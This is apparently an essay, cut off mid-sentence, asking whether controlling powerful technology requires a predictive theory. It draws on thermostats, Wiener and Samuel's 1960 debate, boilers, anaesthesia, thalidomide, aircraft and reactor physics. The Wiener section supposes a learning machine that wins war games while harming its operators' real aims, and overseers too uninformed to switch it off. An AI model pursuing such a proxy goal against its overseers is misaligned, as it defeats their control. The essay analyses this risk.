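# Whether Controlling a Powerful Technology Requires a Predictive Theory of Its Behaviour

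## What would it mean to control a technology without a predictive theory?

Engineers have often run machines that nobody could fully explain, and physicians have prescribed drugs without knowing how they act in the body. Engineers and philosophers of technology have long asked whether people can do the same with a very powerful technology. The question now matters in practice because developers produce the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training, which yields working software without an explanation of how it works. Some people conclude that nobody can control such a system until there is a science that predicts its behaviour. Others answer that people have always kept machines safe mainly through measurement, testing and correction, and that the explanation usually came afterwards.

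In this dispute, control means keeping a system's behaviour within limits people have chosen, which includes being able to stop or correct the system. A predictive theory explains how a system works and lets people calculate what it will do in conditions nobody has tried. Even a convincing account does not qualify if it only explains failures after they happen.

### A thermostat and the house it heats

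The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control in animals and machines, used the household thermostat as an example of a machine that corrects itself without human intervention. If the room is colder than the temperature someone has set, the thermostat opens a damper or increases the flow of fuel; if the room is warmer, it cuts the flow. It has no data on the thickness of the walls, the weather or the number of guests. It measures only the room's temperature and acts on the difference between that and the setting, which engineers call feedback.

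Wiener also gave the algebra that explains why these details matter so little. In the simplest kind of loop, a machine multiplies its input by A, and the loop subtracts λ times the output from the input. The whole system then multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA). When wear or load changes A by a small percentage, the output changes by that percentage divided by 1 + λA. If λA is 9, a 10 per cent fall in A reduces the output by only about 1 per cent.

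The designer of a thermostat still has to know that more fuel makes the house warmer, and roughly how quickly, because a badly designed thermostat, as Wiener noted, can make the temperature swing violently. He compared this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who reaches for a cigarette and overshoots it, first one way and then the other. He also described a patient who has healthy muscles but no longer receives sensations from his legs, and who falls over when blindfolded. So feedback needs a reliable reading and a response in proportion to it.

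If a model is any representation, in a person, an equation or a machine, from which someone can compute how the system will respond, then even the designer's rough idea of the system counts as one. Every predictive theory supplies a model, but most models are much cruder than a theory.

### Four grades of knowledge

Between a full theory and complete ignorance there is a good deal of room, and a heated house is enough to show it.

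A physicist can have a theory of the mechanism. Let T be the indoor temperature, O the outdoor temperature, P the heat from the furnace, k the heat the building loses per degree of difference, and C the heat needed to warm the building by one degree. Then C·dT/dt = P − k(T − O), and the temperature settles at O + P/k. A furnace of 6,000 watts, in a house that loses 200 watts per degree, will keep the rooms 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. The physicist can work this out before anyone installs the furnace, for a colder winter than any on record, or for the same house with another window. A mechanism theory therefore lets an operator choose between designs without building them and know beforehand which untried conditions are dangerous.

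The owner may have only a notebook of fuel bills. Plotted against the outdoor temperature, the bills fall near a straight line, which is good enough for ordering next winter's oil. This is an empirical regularity, a measured pattern that people can extrapolate without being able to explain it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that scientists found the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke as regularities and understood them only later. An operator can use a regularity to forecast and plan, but can't tell from the line alone when the pattern will stop holding, for instance on a night when the fuel pipe freezes.

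Someone can know a bound on the worst a machine can do without being able to predict its behaviour. If the furnace cannot deliver more than 6,000 watts, a jammed thermostat on a freezing day heats the rooms to 30 degrees Celsius and no further, which is unpleasant but survivable. The owner cannot use that bound to predict tonight's temperature, but can go to sleep without knowing how the thermostat works or whether it will fail. Robert Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) gives the example of a steam locomotive, whose safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive almost never leaves its rails. A bound still depends on theory, but that theory need only cover the rails or the furnace's capacity.

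Finally, an operator who has only an error signal knows how far the result is from the target, but nothing more. The operator can correct an error after it occurs, provided the correction comes before the damage, but cannot forecast results and can compare two designs only by building both.

The higher of these grades do not always include the lower ones. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of neural networks that would favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. An operator could therefore have a theory of a system without the worst-case guarantee that matters most for safety, or the reverse.

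### One device, a class of devices, a society

Controlling a technology can mean controlling a single device, a whole class of devices, or the effects of their widespread use. A thermostat controls one furnace. A government that regulates furnaces needs knowledge that holds across the whole class, including furnaces that people will build badly and neglect. Oil heating also affects city air, fuel imports and household budgets, and a perfect thermostat in every home would not control those effects.

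Elkus's essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) follows this divergence through the twentieth century. For Wiener, the problem was that a machine may do things its designer neither wanted nor foresaw. Later critics asked whose needs the machine served. Security software designed for large organisations with well-financed enemies can work as intended and still fail to protect a teenager with an old laptop who has neither the money nor the time to set it up. Elkus also quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that social policy problems have no definitive description and that a plural society has no undisputed public good. This is a serious obstacle to feedback, which needs an agreed goal, just as a thermostat needs a setting. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology's effects on society are also hardest to foresee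 while the technology is still easy to change.

The same distinction applies to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI systems. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, those risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace when developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that could halt its own system at any moment would control that one device, but it could not halt modified copies on other people's computers, and shutting down its own system would do little to reverse changes that had already occurred in the labour market.

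### How developers make a large AI model

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the model's makers choose the architecture (how the operations connect), the data, the task (a formula for the size of the model's errors, known as the loss) and the learning rule. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text. The weights start at random values. A computer then measures the loss on some of the data, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes all the changes at once. In symbols, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over trillions of text fragments, for networks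 with hundreds of billions of weights. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025.

Developers then refine the model through post-training, on which improvements in capability increasingly depend, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the learning rule shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a conventional program, a rule such as "refuse this request" is a line of code that a programmer wrote and can later find. A trained model has no such line, because its developers choose the examples and the scores, and the behaviour results from billions of small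 adjustments that no person made individually. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight and every step of training, so the obstacle to understanding a neural network is complexity rather than concealment. They also say that developers found their training methods largely by trial and error. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, states that people still understand very little about how such networks work. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls new capabilities and behaviours "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Developers do have at least one strong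 regularity, the scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it, but nobody can yet explain why the loss falls at the rate it does.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener raised much the same question in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore stay open to human correction. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but argued that this might take years or generations, while the machine finished its work in an afternoon.

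Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simpler ones gave fixed numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. The learning programs stopped from time to time to review past games and changed the weights to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, they could beat their programmer, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped their maker's completely effective control. This is a modest claim, since a losing programmer could still switch the machine off and the program still played the end game clumsily.

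Being able to switch a machine off does not help if nobody knows that it needs switching off. Wiener treated human supervision as a feedback loop and compared the supervisor to a patient who cannot feel his legs. The supervisor may have ample power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know that he should. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt an owner who learned only after six months that the bottles were not selling. Wiener's other example was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It could not be trained on real wars, because enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started,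 they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). A machine's apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel later praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed, in contrast with the 1960 essay. His reply is a good answer to anyone who credits machines with a will, though neither he nor Wiener had seen a system whose makers specified only the training. The reply is much weaker against the argument about time, because a program can faithfully follow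 its programmer's rules to a result that the programmer understands too late.

### The two positions

Worden makes a strong case for needing a theory. Suppose a device multiplies numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table, and nobody knows where the table came from. If it passes 120 tests, people know only that those 120 entries are right, because nothing connects them with the rest. People trust a pocket calculator after equally little testing because they have a theory of how it works. They can prove from the theory that the calculator's method works for every pair of numbers, and they use the tests to check the theory. Worden argues that a neural network is like the table, because its only exact description is a list of billions of weights, and people can learn what it will do only by running it. On this view, no number of successful trials can support a safety case, the structured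 argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Worden allows one way out, a guardrail that prevents harm whatever the network does, but people would need a theory of the network and guardrail together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that with AI systems people could not stop, they might not get a second attempt after a failure.

The opposing case draws on the history of engineering. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and gave people a reason to develop it. Aeroplanes came from trial and error and the imitation of nature, and aerodynamic theory followed. Simon and colleagues give this same history, even though they want a theory of neural networks and expect to get one. Requiring a theory first would have ruled out steam boilers and many medicines, along with much of the experience that led to the theories. Builders measured what a machine did and corrected it, made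 parts stronger than their calculations required, and changed working designs a little at a time, so that most failures were small and they learned from each one. On this view, people can control a machine whose next action they cannot predict, as long as they notice when it goes wrong and can correct it before the harm becomes irreversible.

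## Which dangerous technologies were made safe before they were understood?

People who think control can come before theory usually cite steam boilers, medicines and aircraft. In all three, accidents became far rarer while important parts of the science were still missing. But the three histories differ a good deal in how much theory people lacked, how long the improvement took and how many people died first.

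### Steam boilers

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, but physicists did not work out the basic laws of thermodynamics until around 1850. Until then, builders had to learn from explosions. The first deadly one on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, and over the next three decades 230 boats blew up, 185 of them on western rivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

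People had many explanations for boiler explosions. One respected engineer held that an overheated boiler would turn any added water into steam at once, with explosive force. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applying science to manufacturing, began to test these claims, and the US Treasury soon contributed about $1,500. The investigators built a small boiler of glass and a larger one of iron. When they let water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell. In an abandoned quarry they fed steam slowly into a boiler until it exploded, which disproved the steamboat men's belief as well. They also examined the metal plugs that French law required, which were supposed to melt and give warning when a boiler overheated. Steam pressure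 could squeeze some ingredients out of the alloy and stop the plug from working as intended. The investigators solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube. Meanwhile the chemist Walter Johnson measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

The institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress took no interest at first. In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat bill at President Van Buren's urging, but the House of Representatives did not pass it until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. Of the more than 300 passengers aboard, 117 survived. The new law gave inspectors almost no power to stop a boat that failed inspection, and Congress did not correct this until 1852. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* notes that the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865, after both laws, is still the worst maritime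 disaster in American history.

Thermodynamics did not end boiler explosions. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, cites an insurer's count of 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. ASME's figure is 159 explosions. The period handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt, and reports about the same average over ten years. The causes were fairly well understood by then. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* had already attributed a very large share of explosions to carelessness, such as allowing a valve to stick.

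The lasting remedy was a common standard with legal force. After a boiler explosion wrecked a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, killing 58 people, the state published boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915, which most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote into law, as ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in North America in the ten years to 2001, just under 13 a year. Adjusted for population, that is roughly a hundredth of the American death rate in 1880. The code was not the only reason for the fall, because electric motors also replaced many factory steam engines. Still, it is hard to think of a better-documented case of people making a machine safe by studying its failures.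 The code came 99 years after the first steamboat deaths, and for much of that time people lacked the will to act more than the knowledge.

### Drugs, trials and thalidomide

Anaesthesia became much safer without a full explanation of how it works. In October 1846 the Boston dentist William Morton used ether to keep a patient unconscious during an operation. He had no idea how it worked, and pharmacologists still dispute parts of the answer. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy girl of 15, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform for the removal of a toenail. The London physician John Snow worked out how much vapour air holds at each temperature, built inhalers that regulated the dose, and collected the details of some fifty deaths. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found separately that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs.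 This relationship was useful but did not explain the mechanism. Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled the published figures in *The Lancet* in 2012 and found that deaths due to anaesthesia alone had fallen from 357 per million operations before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

An anaesthetist can tell within minutes from a patient's breathing, colour and pulse whether the dose is wrong, and sooner with modern monitors. A physician treating tuberculosis has no such signal, since some patients recover untreated and others die whatever anyone does. In its 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin, the British Medical Research Council therefore used random numbers to decide which of 107 patients with similar disease would get the drug and bed rest, and which would get bed rest alone. Specialists then read the X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. After six months,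 4 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 14 of the 52 others.

Random allocation lets a trial take the place of a theory. It should spread age, diet, the strain of the bacteria and any unknown causes evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences, and a statistician can calculate how large those are likely to be. If streptomycin did nothing, the same 18 patients would have died whichever group they were in, and the chance of four or fewer of them being in the treated group would have been less than one in a hundred. So the doctors could conclude that the drug worked years before biochemists learned how it disables the bacterium.

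But the trial's result applies only to the patients, dose and period it tested. Five years later, 32 of the treated patients had died, compared with 35 of the others, because the bacteria had become resistant in many of those treated. Doctors then found in further trials that adding a second drug delayed resistance. They could have predicted resistance from a theory of bacterial evolution, and it surprised few bacteriologists.

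Thalidomide showed how dangerous a drug can be when it has effects that its tests don't cover. The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, having found no dose that killed its laboratory rodents, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it damaged about 10,000 children worldwide, often by stunting their arms and legs, before the firm withdrew it in November 1961. A randomised trial of thalidomide as a sleeping pill would probably have shown that adults slept well. The drug harms an embryo only during a few weeks early in pregnancy, so to detect the harm, a trial would have had to enrol women in those weeks and follow them until they gave birth.

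Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, linked thalidomide to the limb defects from cases among their own patients, which was possible because such defects so rarely have another cause. A drug that raised the rate of some common defect by a tenth might have stayed on sale for decades. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of safety was too thin, and in 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove through controlled studies that their drugs worked. Researchers in Japan identified the protein through which thalidomide damages embryos only in 2010. By then, American doctors had been prescribing it again for twelve years, first for a complication of leprosy, with compulsory pregnancy tests. People could therefore prevent a second disaster without a theory of how the drug caused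 harm, although the lack of one had left them exposed to the first.

### Aircraft

The Wright brothers began with some theory, but their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the published tables implied. So they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wing shapes and designed their next glider from the results. Ludwig Prandtl's mathematical theory of the lift of a real wing came during the First World War, when thousands of aeroplanes were already flying.

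Air travel became much safer over a period in which the basic theory of flight hardly changed. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a nearly fortyfold fall in risk.

Some of the improvement came directly from crashes. In the early 1950s two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows and that pressure tests had failed to reveal the danger. The company's test fuselage had survived thousands more pressure cycles than the aircraft that crashed, because earlier trials well above working pressure had toughened the metal where cracks would start. Manufacturers have rounded their windows ever since.

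### Why Downer thinks reactors are different

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, finds the safety of airliners puzzling. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that the reliability people demand of such machines should be impossible to achieve, because even the most careful tests and models can contain hidden mistakes. The American aviation regulator expects each safety-critical system to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails, and a test of a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that.

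Engineers therefore test the parts separately and multiply their probabilities of failure. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given time, two of them have a one in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent. But birds fly in flocks, and a flock that stops one engine may well stop another. Testers check engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, and experts still disagree about which species to use, how many and at what speed. These doubts hardly matter at ordinary levels of reliability, but when engineers claim one failure in a billion hours, a very small mistake about birds can add more risk than the calculation allows in total.

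Yet airliners do perform about as well as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators really get their confidence from the record of earlier aircraft, not from the calculations. They check that the changes are small and expect the new model to do about as well. Manufacturers help by changing very little. They left fly-by-wire controls and composite materials to the military for decades, although both saved weight and fuel. Manufacturers also spend years investigating a single accident, sometimes searching the ocean floor for wreckage. The lessons tend to be extremely specific, such as how metal fatigues around a particular pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and they stay useful only while the design stays much the same.

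Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with almost every convention of the standard jet. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer calls this record ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners, but a single crash is weak evidence of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

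Downer thinks reactors lack both the operating experience and the stable designs that aviation has. About 400 reactors were operating before the Fukushima accident of 2011. They were of several basic types and generations, and builders adapted even nominally identical plants to their sites. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said the reactors involved were unlike those elsewhere. Downer points out that if reactors differ that much, accident-free years at one plant are not evidence of another's safety either. Reactor regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

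The accident record is consistent with this, though thin. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of reactor core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima count as one case or three. Even a conservative calculation implied about one. If the true expectation were one, chance would produce three or more cases about 8 per cent of the time, and five or more less than half of 1 per cent of the time. So after half a century of nuclear power, whether the official estimate looks unlucky or plainly wrong depends on how one accident is counted.

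### A reply from the nuclear record

Engineers can learn about reactors from incidents less serious than meltdowns. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes an international system through which plants report incidents so that others can avoid repeating them. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events that experts have classified by origin, chain of failures and contributing factors. Even if no two reactors are alike, they all have pumps, valves, backup generators and operators who get tired. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the yearly rate per reactor of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, as one would expect if the industry learns from experience. Downer himself has written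 that reactor control rooms could make better use of near misses, as aviation does.

How far this answers him depends on whether small accidents help predict large ones. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, fitted a statistical curve to the severity of minor events and found that the largest accidents follow a separate, "runaway" pattern. If that is right, a falling rate of minor accidents is welcome but is weak evidence that another accident like Fukushima has become less likely.

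A more promising objection is that the nuclear industry partly chose its handicap. According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, Tom Wellock's history of American nuclear regulation, a typical airliner 25 years after the Wrights' first flight was an open-cockpit biplane for up to four passengers. Twenty-five years after the first nuclear chain reaction, the United States had about eight commercial plants running and another 23 under construction, and plants were getting larger. Utilities ordered new designs before anyone had finished the previous generation. A slower industry that built many small, identical reactors could have earned more of the confidence that Downer reserves for aircraft, though it would still have had only hundreds of machines, compared with many thousands in aviation.

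Downer's account of aviation also defines cautious change somewhat loosely. MIT Technology Review reported that composites would make up half of the structure of Boeing's 787, against 12 per cent in the 777. Downer acknowledges research in which many engineers called this a radical change, but he counts it as cautious because the military had used composites first. If every innovation that works is counted as a small step, no evidence could show his theory to be wrong. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015) does support him, arguing that long-range airliners had changed only incrementally in fifty years and still had the same tubular body and swept wings.

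### When trial and error works

Boilers, anaesthetics and airliners had several things in common. Each failure killed people, sometimes hundreds, but left everyone else able to investigate and change the design. Nobody could overlook an exploded steamboat or a patient dead on the operating table. The harm followed its cause within minutes or, with metal fatigue, a few years, and investigators could usually trace it to a part or a dose. The lessons also applied to many similar boilers, patients and aircraft. Thalidomide met these conditions only in part, and it harmed thousands of children in the four years before it was withdrawn.

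Leaded petrol is an unusually good test because it caused both a quick harm and a slow one. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became delirious and died within days. Newspapers reported the deaths, several authorities banned the fuel, and the manufacturers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General investigated. His committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926 with stricter precautions in the plants. Up to that point, the response was similar to the one for boilers, but faster.

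The harm from leaded petrol exhaust was hard to detect. Lead lowers a child's IQ by a few points over several years, a loss that neither a parent nor a doctor can see in a single child. Almost everyone breathed the exhaust, so there were few unexposed people for comparison. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors considered normal were about a hundred times the natural level. In 1979 Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower test scores. The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, more than seventy years after the first sales. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

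The case of leaded gasoline is uncomfortable for both positions because people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. He did not need a detailed theory of how lead damages the brain to predict this. The authorities waited for visible victims, but this kind of harm does not produce any. When damage is slow and diffuse, trial and error works only if someone already suspects the damage and sets out to measure it.

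The signal also has to reach someone who will act on it. When the Treasury sent investigators to steamboat owners in 1830, the owners refused to help and said explosions were none of the government's business. Aviation has better habits, but they can decay. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats such an ordinary mistake as a sign that the company was losing the culture that had made its aircraft reliable.

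### How much theory was really missing?

The boiler makers lacked thermodynamics, but they had a fair theory of when the iron would tear, which was what they most needed to know. In a cylinder of radius r, with walls of thickness t and steam at pressure p, the stress in the metal is about pr/t. If a boiler has a radius of half a metre, walls one centimetre thick and steam at ten times atmospheric pressure, the stress is about 50 times the steam pressure, or 500 atmospheres. If samples of the same plate tear at 3,500 atmospheres, the boiler has a safety margin of seven. Walter Johnson's measurements supplied the strength of the metal, and later codes prescribed the margin. Engineers could apply the formula to a boiler that nobody had built, which is prediction in the full sense, even though they couldn't use it to calculate how efficiently the engine would run.

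A safety valve made that knowledge useful even when the operator was bad. It opened at a set pressure however hot the fire burned, much like the guardrail that Worden would accept around a neural network. The theory of plates could not predict rust or an engineer tying the valve down, so inspectors had to look for both.

Aircraft designers had at least as much to work with, since they could calculate the loads on a wing and test a sample to destruction. Simon and colleagues note that aerodynamic theory, once it arrived, made better aircraft possible, so the long improvement in safety did not come from trial and error alone. Drugs come closest to control without a theory, but chemists could make the same molecule every time, and the human body changes very little from one decade to the next. A trial of last year's drug would be much less useful if patients' biochemistry changed every few months.

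These cases are good evidence that people can control a machine without a complete theory of it, but much weaker evidence that people can do so without knowing its limits.

### The technologies nobody cites

Boilers and airliners are also a biased sample, because they come to mind as technologies still in use. Passenger airships fell out of use after the British R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights before its operators gave up; two of the aircraft crashed. Doctors once prescribed radium tonics, and shoe shops once X-rayed children's feet. People controlled these technologies by abandoning them rather than by gradually making them safe. They could do this because cities did not depend on airships and patients did not need radium tonics.

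Nobody has a complete list of dangerous technologies introduced without a theory, so nobody can say what share were corrected in time. Even with such a list, historians could study only technologies whose failures people survived, so a long record of survivable accidents is weak evidence that every accident will be survivable.

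## What did theory predict, and what did it miss, in nuclear technology?

Nuclear engineers had a theory of how a reactor would work before they built one, whereas boiler makers had working engines long before they had thermodynamics. When the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they used the theory to decide how to build it and when to stop building. Nuclear technology is therefore the best example for people who think theory should come first, although it also produced several damaging surprises.

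### Chicago Pile-1

A neutron that hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer of the two main forms of uranium, can split it. The split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The course of this chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate, and if k is above 1, it grows until something stops it. Engineers call a system unstable when a small deviation grows by itself in this way.

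Neutrons also escape through the surface of a reactor or are lost to materials that absorb them. A larger reactor loses a smaller share through its surface, so k rises with size and reaches 1 at the critical size. Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in every other layer. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. The team built the reactor in a squash court under the stands of a football field.

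The physicists had measured k for each combination of materials in smaller experimental piles and calculated the critical size from the results. The full pile needed less material than they expected. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, reports that it became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The team had put up a tent of rubberised balloon cloth around the pile so that they could pump out the air if k turned out too low.

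The team got a much better prediction from measurements of the growing pile. Fermi (1952) described the method in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile below the critical size multiplies them. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and every morning they measured its radioactivity. The count, A, rose from 42 a minute at 15 layers to 12,400 at 54 layers. In theory A would become infinite at the critical size, but it is hard to judge from a rising curve where that will happen. So Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is the effective radius of the pile, because it falls to zero at that size. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, and the team stopped building after layer 57.

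The method also erred on the side of safety. The curve flattened as the pile grew, so a straight line through early readings would have put the critical point too early, and anyone relying on it would have become careful sooner than necessary. A line through the readings at layers 15 and 29, for example, puts the critical point at layer 49.

On the evening of 1 December, according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the finished pile and were certain that it would sustain a reaction once they withdrew the control rods. It did so the next day, at a power of about half a watt. Fermi had used theory to choose which quantity to plot and foil measurements to find where it would reach zero, and he would have had trouble with either one alone.

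### Delayed neutrons

A neutron in a graphite reactor lasts about a thousandth of a second before it splits a nucleus or disappears. Suppose that k is 1.001, so that the excess reactivity, ρ, is about 0.001. If all the new neutrons appeared at once, their number would grow by a tenth of a per cent every thousandth of a second. The power would grow e-fold (about 2.7 times) in a time equal to the neutron lifetime divided by ρ, which is 0.001/0.001, or one second. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 10^26 in a minute, but the reactor would destroy itself long before then.

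Fortunately, a small fraction of the neutrons are delayed, because some fragments of a split nucleus release a neutron only after several seconds. Let β be the delayed fraction, 0.0065, and λ the decay constant, 0.08 per second, which corresponds to an average delay of 12.5 seconds. As long as ρ is smaller than β, the reaction cannot grow on the prompt neutrons alone, so the delayed ones limit how fast it grows. The time for e-fold growth is then roughly (β − ρ)/(λρ), or 0.0055/0.00008, which is 69 seconds, or about 70 after allowing for the lifetime of the prompt neutrons. At that rate, the power slightly more than doubles in a minute.

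Fermi's figures agree with this formula. With every absorber out of the pile, k was about 1.0006, for which the formula gives 123 seconds, and he reported about two minutes. This was slow enough for an operator to run the pile by hand. He pulled out the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, waited a few minutes for the power to rise, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. He then moved it a centimetre or two from time to time, mainly to correct for changes in atmospheric pressure. A thermostat uses the same kind of feedback. Control theory limits how slow a controller of an unstable system can be, but Fermi's operators were well within these limits. They also had safety rods, which weights would pull into the pile if the neutron count passed a set limit.

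The delay helps only while ρ stays below β. Above that, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and the time for e-fold growth falls to about 0.001/(ρ − β) seconds. Fermi found that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. That is about half the distance between a steady reactor and a runaway, though in most of physics it would be excellent agreement. A rough calculation from his dimensions suggests that the complete sphere in the original plan, with equally good materials at the top and every absorber removed, would have had a k of about 1.008, and that its power would have grown e-fold about every half a second. The plan included a margin to make sure the pile would work, and that margin raised the risk of a runaway. The nightly measurements, and the cadmium strips kept in the pile as it grew, protected the team from the error in k.

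### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

Fermi could approach the critical size one layer at a time, but the physicists designing the bomb had another worry that they could not investigate gradually. If an explosion heated the air enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark from the time that this "would be the ultimate catastrophe". Nobody could test the idea without risking that catastrophe.

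They had to settle it by calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Inside Science dates to 1946. That was a year after the first bomb test, so those who went ahead with the test relied on earlier versions of the argument.

The argument compares how fast hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, no fire can spread. Wherever the three physicists were unsure, they chose the assumption that made a fire more likely to spread. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used an upper limit, assuming that two nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. They also assumed that all the energy stayed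 where the reaction had released it.

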